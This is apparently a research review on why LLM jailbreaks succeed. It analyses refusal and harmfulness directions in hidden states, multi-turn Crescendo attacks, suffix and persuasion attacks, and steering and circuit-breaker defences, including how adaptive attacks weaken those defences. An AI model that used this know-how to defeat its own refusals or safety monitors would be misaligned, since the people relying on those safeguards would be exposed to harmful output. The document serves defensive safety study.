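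This study shows that we can't infer a common internal cause from similar harmful behaviour, but it has only indirect implications for jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights. Two prompts act on the same network, so they may be more likely to share a mechanism than two different ways of retraining it. The study also had no repeated training runs, and the amount of training differed between methods, so imitation may have caused more damage partly because there was more of it.

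### Which results tell the accounts apart

The language results fit every account. A model may misunderstand a request in Yoruba, or its safety training may have covered too little Yoruba, and either could weaken its refusal signal. The clusters in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* also fit every account, since under any of them prompts with similar wording and meaning should produce similar states.

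The instruction to reply with a letter is more useful evidence because it changes little else in the prompt. Its effect supports the explanation that the model has competing objectives over the explanation that the question's meaning changed. The weaker refusal signal in Llama shows how this conflict might work inside the model, but the instruction came first, and we could have predicted its effect without measuring anything inside the model. The geometric account would add to the explanation only if the signal predicted which questions the model still refuses when given the instruction.

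The transfer between nonsense suffixes and readable jailbreaks is the hardest result for a purely semantic account to explain. It could be explained by saying that every successful jailbreak makes the request seem acceptable to the model, and that the suffixes do this in a way people can't read. But "meaning" would then refer to something that can be detected only by measuring the model's internals, which would make the semantic account hard to distinguish from the geometric one. The weight this result deserves also depends on tests with harmless requests and look-alike prompts, which are missing.

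These studies don't show that every jailbreak works through the refusal direction. The evidence from Qwen3 is weak, none of the studies measured the signal for changes of tense, and Kirch and colleagues' results are compatible with features specific to each attack.

The tense experiment could be a better test than any of these, because it produces many versions of each request, some of which succeed while others fail. Researchers could run it on models with public weights, such as Gemma-2 9B, and compare successful and failed past-tense rewrites of the same request, which would have nearly the same topic, tense, length and style. If the successful rewrites had a lower refusal signal, and restoring only that signal made the model refuse them while it still answered harmless questions about the past, the geometric account would explain something that the other two do not. If the signal were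 the same in both groups, the cause would have to be some other part of the hidden state or small differences in wording.

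## Whether the model misses the harm or recognises it and answers anyway

A jailbreak can weaken a model's refusal signal in two ways. It may lower the harm signal, which is the hidden state's position along a harmfulness direction, and the refusal signal then falls with it. Or it may leave the harm signal unchanged but weaken its effect on the refusal signal.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 4, and that signal is normally 0.9 times its harm signal. A plain harmful request produces a harm signal of 8 and therefore a refusal signal of 7.2. One jailbreak lowers the harm signal to 3, which lowers the refusal signal to 2.7. Another leaves the harm signal at 8 but cuts the multiplier to 0.3, which lowers the refusal signal to 2.4. The model answers both, and a researcher who measured only the refusal signal would see nearly the same drop.

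The semantic account predicts that the model misses the harm. If a story works by disguising what the request means, the model's harm signal should be weaker. The model can recognise the harm and answer anyway only if refusal is a partly separate mechanism, so that one signal can change without the other. An instruction to reply with a single letter plausibly causes this kind of failure, since it makes refusing harder without making the question safer. A defensive monitor that reads the harm signal could catch this kind of jailbreak but would miss one that disguises the harm.

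### The harm signal in successful jailbreaks

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* tests whether jailbreaks work by making the model miss the harm. It uses ChatGPT to rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, and takes the difference between the model's mean states on the two sets at the end of the prompt. It then measures the cosine similarity between this direction and the model's states on successful jailbreaks.

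The first version of the study, from June 2024, covered only Vicuna 13B. Plain harmful requests had an average similarity of 0.55. Most of the successful jailbreaks had a lower similarity, though several types, including the request for an encyclopaedia article, didn't fit the pattern. In the October version, successful jailbreaks lowered the similarity in most of the four models, with the largest drops in Vicuna 13B and much smaller ones in MPT 7B.

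Jailbreaks that lowered the harm signal more didn't necessarily work better. Hiding the request among poems or unrelated tasks tended to lower the signal most, but the poems were a weak attack on Qwen. Asking Qwen to play an evil confidant lowered the signal less and worked on 97% of requests. The researchers measured only successful jailbreaks, so failed attempts may lower the signal just as much.

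More basically, their harmfulness direction may partly be a refusal direction. They measured it at the marker tokens, where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction, and adding it to harmless questions made the models refuse. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of each question. The pattern was similar, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This is what we'd expect if part of the original effect was a loss of refusal rather than of harm.

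### Two positions at the end of a prompt

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need requests on which the two differ. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* collects harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment. The paper tests Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

The researchers read the hidden state at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the marker tokens that follow it. The markers seem important for refusal. When they left the markers out, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% in Llama-3.

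At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it answered. They scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

$$s_\ell = \cos(h_\ell,\ \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h_\ell,\ \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

A positive score means the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. In the earlier two-number example, the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Request B, at (2, 8), scores 0.909 − 0.857 = 0.052, and its story version, at (3, 0), scores 0.625 − 0.707 = −0.082.

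At the last token of the request, the states for harmful requests that the models answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and the states for harmless requests that they refused were mostly closer to the harmless average. At the last marker token the pattern reversed, although in Llama-2 only in later layers. So states group mainly by harm at the end of the request and mainly by refusal a few tokens later.

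If so, a jailbreak may resemble a harmless prompt at the last marker only because the model is about to answer both. This weakens the case that the drops reported in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* were in the harm signal.

Information about harm is still present at the markers, though. Ifebi and colleagues trained their language probes there, and most worked well. A trained probe can detect a difference too small to change which average a state is closest to.

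### Asking the model whether the request is harmful

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama-2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama-3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

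Since both directions can cause refusals, this test doesn't show that they do different things. The researchers therefore designed a task in which the harm and refusal directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they ask the model whether the request could cause harm, and tell it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A stronger harm signal should make "Certainly" more likely, while a stronger refusal signal should make "No" more likely.

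In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers found similar results in Llama-3 and with other wordings of the question.

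This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. A general push towards agreement could also produce "Certainly", but it wouldn't explain why the same direction makes models refuse ordinary requests.

The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear. Adding it might slightly raise the model's estimate of harm while making the word "No" much more likely, and the task would show only the second effect. The researchers also added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm. They added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the markers, because it did little when added only to the request.

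Harmfulness directions also seem to vary by subject. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. On harmful requests from that category, subtracting its own direction made the model answer "No" 100% of the time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time, and subtracting the average of all the directions did so 52% of the time. This fits poorly with Shah and colleagues' finding that different kinds of harm mostly share a single direction, though they used a different model.

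### Which jailbreaks leave the harm signal in place

To study jailbreaks, the researchers averaged the score $s_\ell$ over all layers, giving each prompt a harm score at the end of the request and a refusal score at the last marker. Nonsense suffixes and fixed jailbreak templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harm score could stay high. Some persuasive prompts made the harm score negative.

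Their detector, Latent Guard, gives a better idea of how often this happened, because it flags any prompt with a positive harm score. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the two averages. The table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. All the jailbreaks in the table had succeeded.

| Model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Plain harmful, answered | Harmless, refused |
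|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 42% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76% | 46% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent Guard | 91% | 65% | 100% | 59% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 7% | 50% | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen2-7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 75% | 54% | 55% | 92% |
| Qwen2-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 18% | 91% | 59% | 50% |

In every model, at least 91% of successful suffix attacks kept a positive harm score, so these attacks seem to weaken refusal without hiding the harm. Between 25% and 58% of the persuasive prompts scored on the harmless side, and the models answered the rest despite a positive score. All the template attacks kept a positive score in the two Llama models, but only about half did in Qwen2.

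A low harm score for a persuasive prompt may be accurate. The published example turns a demand for a hacking strategy into a hypothetical exercise that concentrates on prevention, which is arguably a less harmful request. The score may also depend on where it is measured, because the state at the last token may reflect the nearest words most strongly. The persuasive example ends with a reassurance about good practice, whereas the template example ends with the harmful request itself. The closing words can't fully explain the scores, though, because suffix attacks end in nonsense and still had positive harm scores.

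The researchers measured these jailbreaks but didn't steer them, so we don't know whether raising the harm signal would restore refusal for a persuasive prompt, or whether it would fail to do so for a suffix.

The harm score also depends heavily on its reference examples. On a set of real user conversations, Latent Guard caught only 34% of unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 32% with Llama-3, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 3. With Llama-2 it caught 73%, but correctly passed only 35% of the safe ones. On another set of harmful texts, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51%, depending on the type of harm. Adding a small number of examples of the relevant type, such as 50 for sexual content, raised this to between 83% and 95%. So a harmful text may score low only because the reference examples don't cover that type of harm, even if the model represents it.

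Retraining also supports the idea that refusal can fail while the harm signal remains. The researchers trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed. Kabir and Tiganj found that imitation training greatly altered their models' internals. The two results may be compatible, because the compliant answers in the first experiment came from the same model with its refusal direction reversed, so learning to imitate them may have required only a small change.

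Ifebi and colleagues propose that both kinds of failure occur in attacks that use other languages. They attribute most failures with translated requests to a weak link between recognising harm and refusing, but think that writing a language in a different script destroys the harm signal itself. For English prompts with only the harmful words translated, they suggest a third kind of failure, in which mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language, largely regardless of how well it represents harm. With Yoruba words, these prompts got past refusal 82% of the time in Llama and 62% in Aya. But the Yoruba words are the ones that make the request harmful, so a model that understands them poorly would also register less harm.

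### Conversations that make a harmful answer look harmless

In a conversation, the model's internal measure of harm can also depend on earlier turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examines five successful Crescendo conversations, which the researchers conducted by hand with Llama-3-8B and a version of it with circuit breakers. This defence trains the model to disrupt its own harmful answers. In a separate automated test with ten harmful goals, Crescendo succeeded 64% of the time on the original model and 54% on the protected one.

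In each of the five conversations, the researchers kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how many earlier turns the model saw. They trained a probe for each model on the states of single-turn answers, using 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful examples. The probes classified more than 99% of held-out tokens correctly. The researchers then measured the share of tokens in the final Crescendo answer that each probe classed as harmful.

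The share tended to fall as the model saw more of the conversation. The biggest drop usually came when the researchers added back just one earlier exchange. The words of the answer never changed, so the earlier conversation must have caused the answer's shift towards harmless text.

Three more comparisons help to identify the cause:

- Putting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference, so it didn't seem to matter whether the model's earlier replies were labelled as its own.
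- Preventing the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations and had little effect in others.
- Replacing the conversation with a direct harmful request consistently raised the harmful share.

The researchers conclude that the conversation keeps the model in a harmless region because no turn is explicitly harmful, which fits the first kind of failure, where the model misses the harm. But the study lacks an important control, in which a harmless conversation on an unrelated subject comes before a direct request and the same answer. The researchers trained the probes only on single-turn examples, so a long conversation of any kind might make the probes label fewer tokens harmful. They acknowledge that the probes may be measuring something other than the model's own notion of harm.

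### Conversations in which harm becomes easier to detect

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using three automated attacks with GPT-4o as the attacker. Crescendo drops refused turns from the conversation. ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through a network of related fictional characters. X-Teaming plans a strategy, then carries it out turn by turn.

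They compared conversations with harmful goals to conversations with harmless ones, and gave each model four versions of the context:

- Full: everything up to the current turn.
- None: only the current message from the user.
- Neutral: unrelated harmless turns, followed by a plain statement of the goal.
- Compressed: the whole conversation in a single user message.

They computed harmfulness directions at the last token of the user's message, from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics. One direction came from the goals alone, another from the goals after neutral turns, and a third from the final turns of full conversations. They tested these on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from a different collection. They also computed a direction at the marker token that ends the message by comparing successful attacks with failed ones.

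Husieva and Alvarez report median AUROC across eight layers, in charts without exact values. AUROC rose from the early turns to the late ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Removing the earlier turns or compressing them into one message usually lowered it. The direction for successful attacks separated conversations less well than the harmfulness directions did, and had only a weak cosine similarity with them.

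Husieva and Alvarez infer that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by suppressing the harm signal. Their results show that information about harm is available late in a conversation, but not that the signal is as strong as it would be for a direct request. They also suggest that the wording of the attacks may become more explicit as they progress, which alone would make them easier to distinguish from harmless conversations. The direction with the clearest rise came from final turns, so it should work better on late turns than on early ones.

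The comparison with refusal is also indirect. Distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones is a different task from distinguishing refused requests from answered ones, and is probably harder than distinguishing harmful goals from harmless ones. The study is correlational because Husieva and Alvarez didn't change hidden states to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They list such interventions as future work.

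### Why the results differ

The studies of conversations conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. The table also includes the drift during generation that TrajGuard detects.

| Study | Tokens measured | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Jailbreak Success* | End of the prompt | Whether the request had a jailbreak | Harm signal usually lower with one |
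| *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* | End of the user's request | Type of jailbreak | Harm signal positive for most suffixes, mixed for persuasion |
| *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* | A fixed harmful answer | Number of earlier turns | Answer closer to harmless text with more turns |
| Husieva and Alvarez | End of the user's message | Stage of the conversation | Harmful goals easier to distinguish at later stages |
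| TrajGuard | The answer during writing | Length of the answer | States drift towards the harmful region |

Both conversation studies included Crescendo attacks and closely related Llama models, so neither the type of attack nor the model easily explains why their results differ. They differ partly because one study measured prompts and the other measured replies. The last message in a Crescendo attack may only ask how people made "them", which seems harmless until earlier turns reveal what "them" refers to, so those turns make the harm in the prompt easier to detect. The reply states the harmful content itself, and the same earlier turns surround it with an innocent subject, such as history, which can make the harm harder to detect.

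The probes in the study of fixed answers also used a boundary derived from single-turn text, while AUROC depends only on how conversations rank against one another. If the boundary is 4, all the harmful conversations score 3 and all the harmless ones score 1, every conversation falls on the harmless side but the AUROC is a perfect 1. A conversation could therefore lower the harm signal overall while making harmful and harmless goals easier to tell apart.

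Compressing a conversation into one message barely changed the states of the fixed answers but usually lowered the AUROC for prompts, which is harder to explain. The measurement position may be responsible, or the harmfulness directions may have depended on the format of the conversations they came from.

The drift in TrajGuard is compatible with the shift towards harmless text in the Crescendo answers. TrajGuard follows an answer as it gets longer, whereas the Crescendo comparison keeps the answer the same and changes what precedes it. For example, the harm signal might rise from 4 to 9 over the course of an answer to a direct request, and from 0 to 5 over the same answer after a Crescendo conversation, staying lower at every token. The two groups built their reference regions differently, one from instructions and the other from the text of answers, so only a test of both effects on the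 same answers could confirm that they are compatible.

For single prompts, token position and attack type explain more of the disagreement. A drop at the last marker may reflect refusal, while a positive score at the end of the request is better evidence that the model recognises the harm. Even at that position, persuasion and suffix attacks gave different results, and templates affected Qwen2 differently from the Llama models, so we shouldn't expect one answer for all jailbreaks.

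### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test the two explanations by restoring one signal at a time. They would take a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, and measure the harm signal at the end of each request and the refusal signal at the last marker. They would then raise the jailbreak's harm signal to its level in the plain request and check whether the refusal signal recovers and the model refuses. In a separate run, they would restore only the refusal signal.

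In the example at the start of this section, the first jailbreak lowered the harm signal from 8 to 3. Restoring it to 8 brings the refusal signal back to 7.2, so the model refuses. The second jailbreak left the harm signal at 8, so there is nothing to restore. Even raising it to 12 would give a refusal signal of only 3.6, because the link between the two signals is still weak. Restoring the refusal signal directly would make the model refuse in both cases. This test alone therefore can't distinguish the explanations.

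The reverse test, like the one proposed earlier for the refusal signal, would lower the plain request's harm signal by as much as the jailbreak does and check whether the model then answers about as often as it does with the jailbreak.

As with other steering tests, researchers would need to check that the model still answers harmless requests under the same change. Here, those requests would use the same jailbreak wording as the harmful ones. Researchers could also ask the model whether the request is harmful, as in the task with "Certainly" and "No", to confirm that the change affected its judgement of harm. The studies here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the experiment should include a larger one.

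For conversations, the researchers would add a control with the same number of harmless turns on an unrelated subject, followed by the direct request. They would measure the harm signal in both the final message and a fixed harmful answer, and report its strength as well as the AUROC. If unrelated turns lowered the signal as much as Crescendo did, long conversations in general would explain the shift towards harmless text. If only Crescendo lowered it, and restoring it made the model stop answering, the model would have been missing the harm.

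## Whether steering or constraining the internal path prevents jailbreaks

Restoring a model's refusal signal can help researchers study jailbreaks, and it might also defend against them. If jailbreaks work by moving hidden states, a developer could push the states back while the model runs, or retrain the model so that the same movement no longer produces a harmful answer. These methods change the path, whereas TrajGuard and similar monitors only track it and stop the answer if it looks dangerous.

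Success against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how well steering or constraining the internal path would prevent jailbreaks in use. We also need to know how often the defence fails when attackers design prompts to get around it, and how many harmless requests the defended model refuses.

### Circuit breakers

A successful jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, however the attacker disguises the request. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models so that the hidden states behind harmful answers no longer produce them, rather than training against specific attacks.

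The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful answers, in many cases without the request that led to them, because a safety-trained model might otherwise refuse before it reached the harmful states. The other contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers run each text through a frozen copy of the original model, which gives a state $h$, and through the model in training, which gives $h'$. The two losses are

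$$L_{\text{break}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h, h')\big), \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of $L_{\text{break}}$ and $L_{\text{keep}}$. At step $t$ of $T$, the weight on $L_{\text{break}}$ is proportional to $1 - t/2T$ and the weight on $L_{\text{keep}}$ to $t/2T$, so training starts with all the weight on $L_{\text{break}}$, which disrupts the harmful states, and ends with equal weights.

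Suppose a harmful answer has the state (3, 4) in the original model. If the new model's state is (4, 3), the cosine similarity and the loss are both 0.96. Training can reduce the loss to zero by moving the state to (4, −3), at right angles to the original. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), wouldn't reduce the loss, which can't fall below zero. The later layers learned to continue a harmful answer from states like (3, 4), so the answer tends to break down when the state is (4, −3).

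Average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B across plain requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which the training had used. On Llama, success fell from 84.9% to 3.3% when the attacker wrote the opening of the harmful answer, which exploits shallow alignment, and from 91.2% to 8.7% when the attacker suppressed refusal by editing the hidden states. The protection therefore doesn't depend much on the refusal direction.

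Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. Refusals of harmless user messages rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. The operators of a busy service would notice this increase.

Zou and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from changing the states. They trained probes on the same two collections and stopped an answer as soon as a probe flagged any token as harmful. They set the cut-off to give about the same rate of mistaken refusals. Over five of the settings on Llama, attacks succeeded 32.6% of the time without a defence, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Reading the states without changing them therefore gave most of the improvement, though the comparison probably favours the probe because the attackers didn't know about it.

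### Later tests of circuit breakers

Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked the protected models with a stronger version of one of the original tests and succeeded every time. The attack assumes more access than an ordinary user has. Schwinn accepts that the result might not carry over to attacks limited to text, but argues that the original robustness claims may be too optimistic.

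Multi-turn conversations are a more practical weakness. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, and in the Crescendo test described earlier, circuit breakers made gradual attacks only slightly less successful. A plausible but unproven explanation is that such conversations make the model's internal states during a harmful answer more like those for harmless text, so the answer never reaches the states that the training disrupted.

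Circuit breakers may also reduce a model's capabilities more than Zou and colleagues found. When a rival group trained them into three newer models, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 48% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, so I wouldn't take these losses as typical, but they suggest the method needs careful tuning. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers hidden states to keep them within learned limits, also reports that circuit breakers protected less well than its own method against both fixed and adaptive attacks.

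### Latent adversarial training

Circuit breakers can disrupt only the kinds of harmful state that the training text produces. Latent adversarial training instead uses an algorithm to search for small changes to the hidden states that would make the model answer harmfully, then trains the model to behave safely despite them.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the method as a comparison and gives its objective. If $f$ is the part of the model before the change, $g$ is the part after it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, training solves

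$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert < 6} \; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

$x$ is a harmful prompt, $y$ is a harmless reply, $\tilde y$ is a harmful one, and $L$ is large when the model gives a reply a low probability. The search picks the change $\delta$ that most favours the harmful reply, and training adjusts the weights to favour the harmless reply again.

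Training covers only movements within the limit on the size of $\delta$. In the earlier two-number example, the story moved request B's state by (1, −8), a distance of about 8.1, so training with a limit of 6 would not have covered it. A real model's states are on a different scale, but the same problem arises if a prompt can move them further than the training search did.

The search also targets particular harmful replies, so it may miss other misbehaviour. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) removes the target and reports that this covers a broader range of behaviour and improves resistance to jailbreaks without making the model less useful.

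*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) applies a similar idea to steering, by simulating jailbroken states and learning how to correct them. It also tests adaptive attacks, in which an algorithm searches for suffixes that work against the steered model. One of these attacks uses knowledge of the steering rule. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often than ordinary suffixes, but much less often than attacks on the undefended model.

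### Steering that leaves harmless prompts alone

The simplest steering defence adds the refusal direction to every prompt's hidden states, which makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the fixed push with one that depends on the state:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix $\Delta$ maps each state $h$ to a steering vector $\Delta h$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The aim is to keep $\Delta h$ close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction $r$ for harmful ones.

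To get the first property, the researchers restrict $\Delta$ to the null space of the harmless states, which consists of the directions in which those states have no component. Suppose three harmless prompts have the states (2, 0), (5, 0) and (−3, 0). Their second number is always zero, so a matrix that ignores the first number gives them no push at all. Now suppose a harmful prompt is at (4, 2) and the refusal direction is (3, 4), as before. The matrix

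$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (4, 2) into (3, 4), so with $\lambda = 1$ the state moves to (7, 6). A harmless prompt at (5, 0) stays where it is.

The example also shows how the method could fail. If a jailbreak moves the harmful prompt to (4, 0.5), the push shrinks to a quarter of its original size, and at (4, 0) the push disappears.

Real harmless prompts are too varied for this to work exactly. The harmless requests in the first example, at (5, 3), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), cover both dimensions and leave no null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore approximate the null space. They take about 14,000 harmless prompts, find the 60% of directions in which the states have the smallest components, and treat those components as zero. They then fit $\Delta$ to 2,000 harmful prompts, with a penalty on its size. Fitting took 90 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, compared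 with 20 minutes for ordinary refusal training on the same amount of data.

The table shows results for seven kinds of attack, none of which Sheng and colleagues used to fit the matrix. The last two columns give the share of dangerous-sounding but harmless questions that each model answered, and its accuracy on school mathematics.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Harmless questions answered | Mathematics |
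|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 52% | 92% | 81% |
| | Fixed refusal direction | 0% | 4% | 65% |
| | Circuit breakers | 16% | 85% | 48% |
| | AlphaSteer | 8% | 91% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79% | 97% | 96% |
| | Fixed refusal direction | 0% | 72% | 1% |
| | Circuit breakers | 13% | 73% | 17% |
| | AlphaSteer | 3% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 75% | 82% | 79% |
| | Fixed refusal direction | 1% | 6% | 0% |
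| | Circuit breakers | 30% | 82% | 73% |
| | AlphaSteer | 2% | 79% | 79% |

AlphaSteer protected the models slightly less than the fixed direction did but kept nearly all of their usefulness. With another selective method, which adds the refusal direction only when a prompt's state passes a threshold, all three models got every mathematics problem wrong. Sheng and colleagues traced Llama's failures to the threshold, which put most mathematics problems on the harmful side.

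AlphaSteer's protection can depend sharply on the strength setting. On Llama, one attack that scrambles the text of a request succeeded 98% of the time at a strength of 0.4, 51% at 0.45 and 1% at 0.5, the setting in the table. A developer who hadn't seen that attack could easily have chosen too low a strength. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a competing method and finds that AlphaSteer offers a worse trade-off, especially on Qwen2.5-7B.

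Sheng and colleagues ran one adaptive test, in which an algorithm with full access to the steered Llama model searched for suffixes that would make it comply. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defence, 20.5% with the fixed direction and 4.5% with AlphaSteer. This is encouraging, but the search ran for only 200 steps and aimed only at compliance. A more demanding test would also reward suffixes that shrink the steering push. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics ran a similar test, in which the attacks also had to evade its detector.

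### Two measurements to set the strength

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, adjust the push using two measurements. One is the state's position along a refusal direction, which they get by subtracting the average state of harmful requests that the model answered from that of harmful requests that it refused. Since both groups are harmful, the difference should mostly reflect refusal. The other is its position along a harmfulness direction, from harmful and harmless requests that the model answered. The new state is

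$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$$

The first push favours refusal and the second favours answering. Zhao and colleagues set the strength of each push with a fitted linear function. $\lambda_r$ increases as the state gets further from refusal, and $\lambda_c$ increases as the state looks more harmless. In their formula, $v_c$ is the projection of the harmfulness direction onto the refusal direction. Both pushes therefore act along the same line, and the harmfulness measurement affects only how far the state moves.

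A rule that steered prompts towards refusal based only on their position along the refusal direction would push everyday instructions harder than nonsense-suffix prompts that the model answered. On Llama-3.1-8B, the everyday instructions averaged −51 on this scale, while the suffix prompts averaged −26. The harmfulness measurement separates the two groups, at 6 for the instructions and −17 for the suffix prompts.

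| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AdaSteer | Harmless questions answered, undefended | Harmless questions answered, AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 8% | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 8% | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 14% | 86% | 93% |

The undefended figure for Llama is the mean of the results for the seven separate attacks, because the average that Zhao and colleagues report doesn't match them. AdaSteer reduced mistaken refusals on two of the models. Much of this comes from the push towards answering. Without it, Llama resisted attacks about as well but answered only 74% of the harmless questions.

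We can't rank AdaSteer against AlphaSteer from these tables because their baselines differ. Both studies used the same three models and several of the same attacks, but undefended Qwen resisted one persona prompt 92% of the time in one study and 25% in the other. AdaSteer's tests also used existing attacks, not ones designed to defeat it. An attacker targeting AdaSteer could manipulate two measurements, and making a prompt look harmless would weaken the defence by increasing the push towards answering.

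### Barrier functions for dialogue

These methods all act on a model's hidden states. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) instead constrains the path of a whole conversation, with the barrier functions engineers use to keep a machine within safe limits.

They treat the conversation as a system with a state $s_k$ at turn $k$. Each user message $u_k$ changes the state according to a learned rule:

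$$s_{k+1} = F(s_k, u_k)$$

In AlphaNeural's copy of the code, *NBF LLM*, the state and the message are each lists of 768 numbers. A second network, the barrier $B$, judges whether a message would take the conversation out of a safe set of states. If we write it so that positive values are safe, the system passes a message to the model only when

$$B(s_k, u_k) \ge 0$$

If the conversation starts in the safe set and every message meets this condition, it should stay there.

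Suppose the state is a single number, the safe set is every value up to 5, and the state changes by the rule $s_{k+1} = 0.8 s_k + u_k$. From a state of 4, a message with $u_k = 1.5$ leads to 4.7, so the system allows it. Sending the same message again would lead to 5.26, so the system blocks it. A filter that judged each message separately would treat both messages the same way.

Hu and colleagues say their framework ensures "invariant safety in multi-turn dialogues". In the journal version (2026), they report that it protects against multi-turn attacks better than the guardrails they compared it with, and strikes a better balance between safety, helpfulness and mistaken refusals.

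The guarantee applies to the learned rule, which may not match the real conversation. In the example, suppose the true rule is $s_{k+1} = 0.9 s_k + u_k$. The system predicts a state of 4.7 after the first message and allows the message, but the state actually reaches 5.1, which is unsafe. The barrier is also learned, so it can misclassify states even when the rule is accurate.

*TRACE* (2026) compares its own defence with the barrier, which it applied to Llama-3.1-8B. The barrier's training data came from four types of multi-turn attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The mismatch could be large, because the two models may reply differently to the same message and so change where the conversation goes next. The training data also contain no adaptive attacks, because the attackers weren't trying to get past a barrier.

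The barrier works on an embedding of the conversation, not on the protected model's hidden states. Its success would therefore support the semantic account at least as much as the trajectory account, as with other embedding paths.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether AlphaSteer works on larger models, and Zhao and colleagues did not test AdaSteer on models with more than 14 billion parameters.

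Work on steering in general provides some indirect evidence. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a non-linear predictor at each layer to recognise a concept, such as harmfulness or Shakespearean English. They then find the direction in which a small change to the hidden state most affects the prediction, and add that direction at every layer. As few as 64 labelled prompts are enough for one concept.

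In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer, larger models are more steerable across hundreds of concepts. This is evidence against the idea that steering works only because small models are simple. But most of those concepts are unrelated to refusal, and it is easier to steer a model safely towards a style or subject than to make it refuse the right requests. The method also adds the same direction for every prompt, and UC San Diego lists adapting it to specific inputs as a next step. Greater steerability could also help attackers, since anyone who can edit a model's hidden states can push it towards harmful answers.

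Less is known about steering reasoning models, which Sheng and colleagues list as untested. These models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the effect of steering could fade or damage the output over many more tokens, and the model may reconsider an early decision to refuse.

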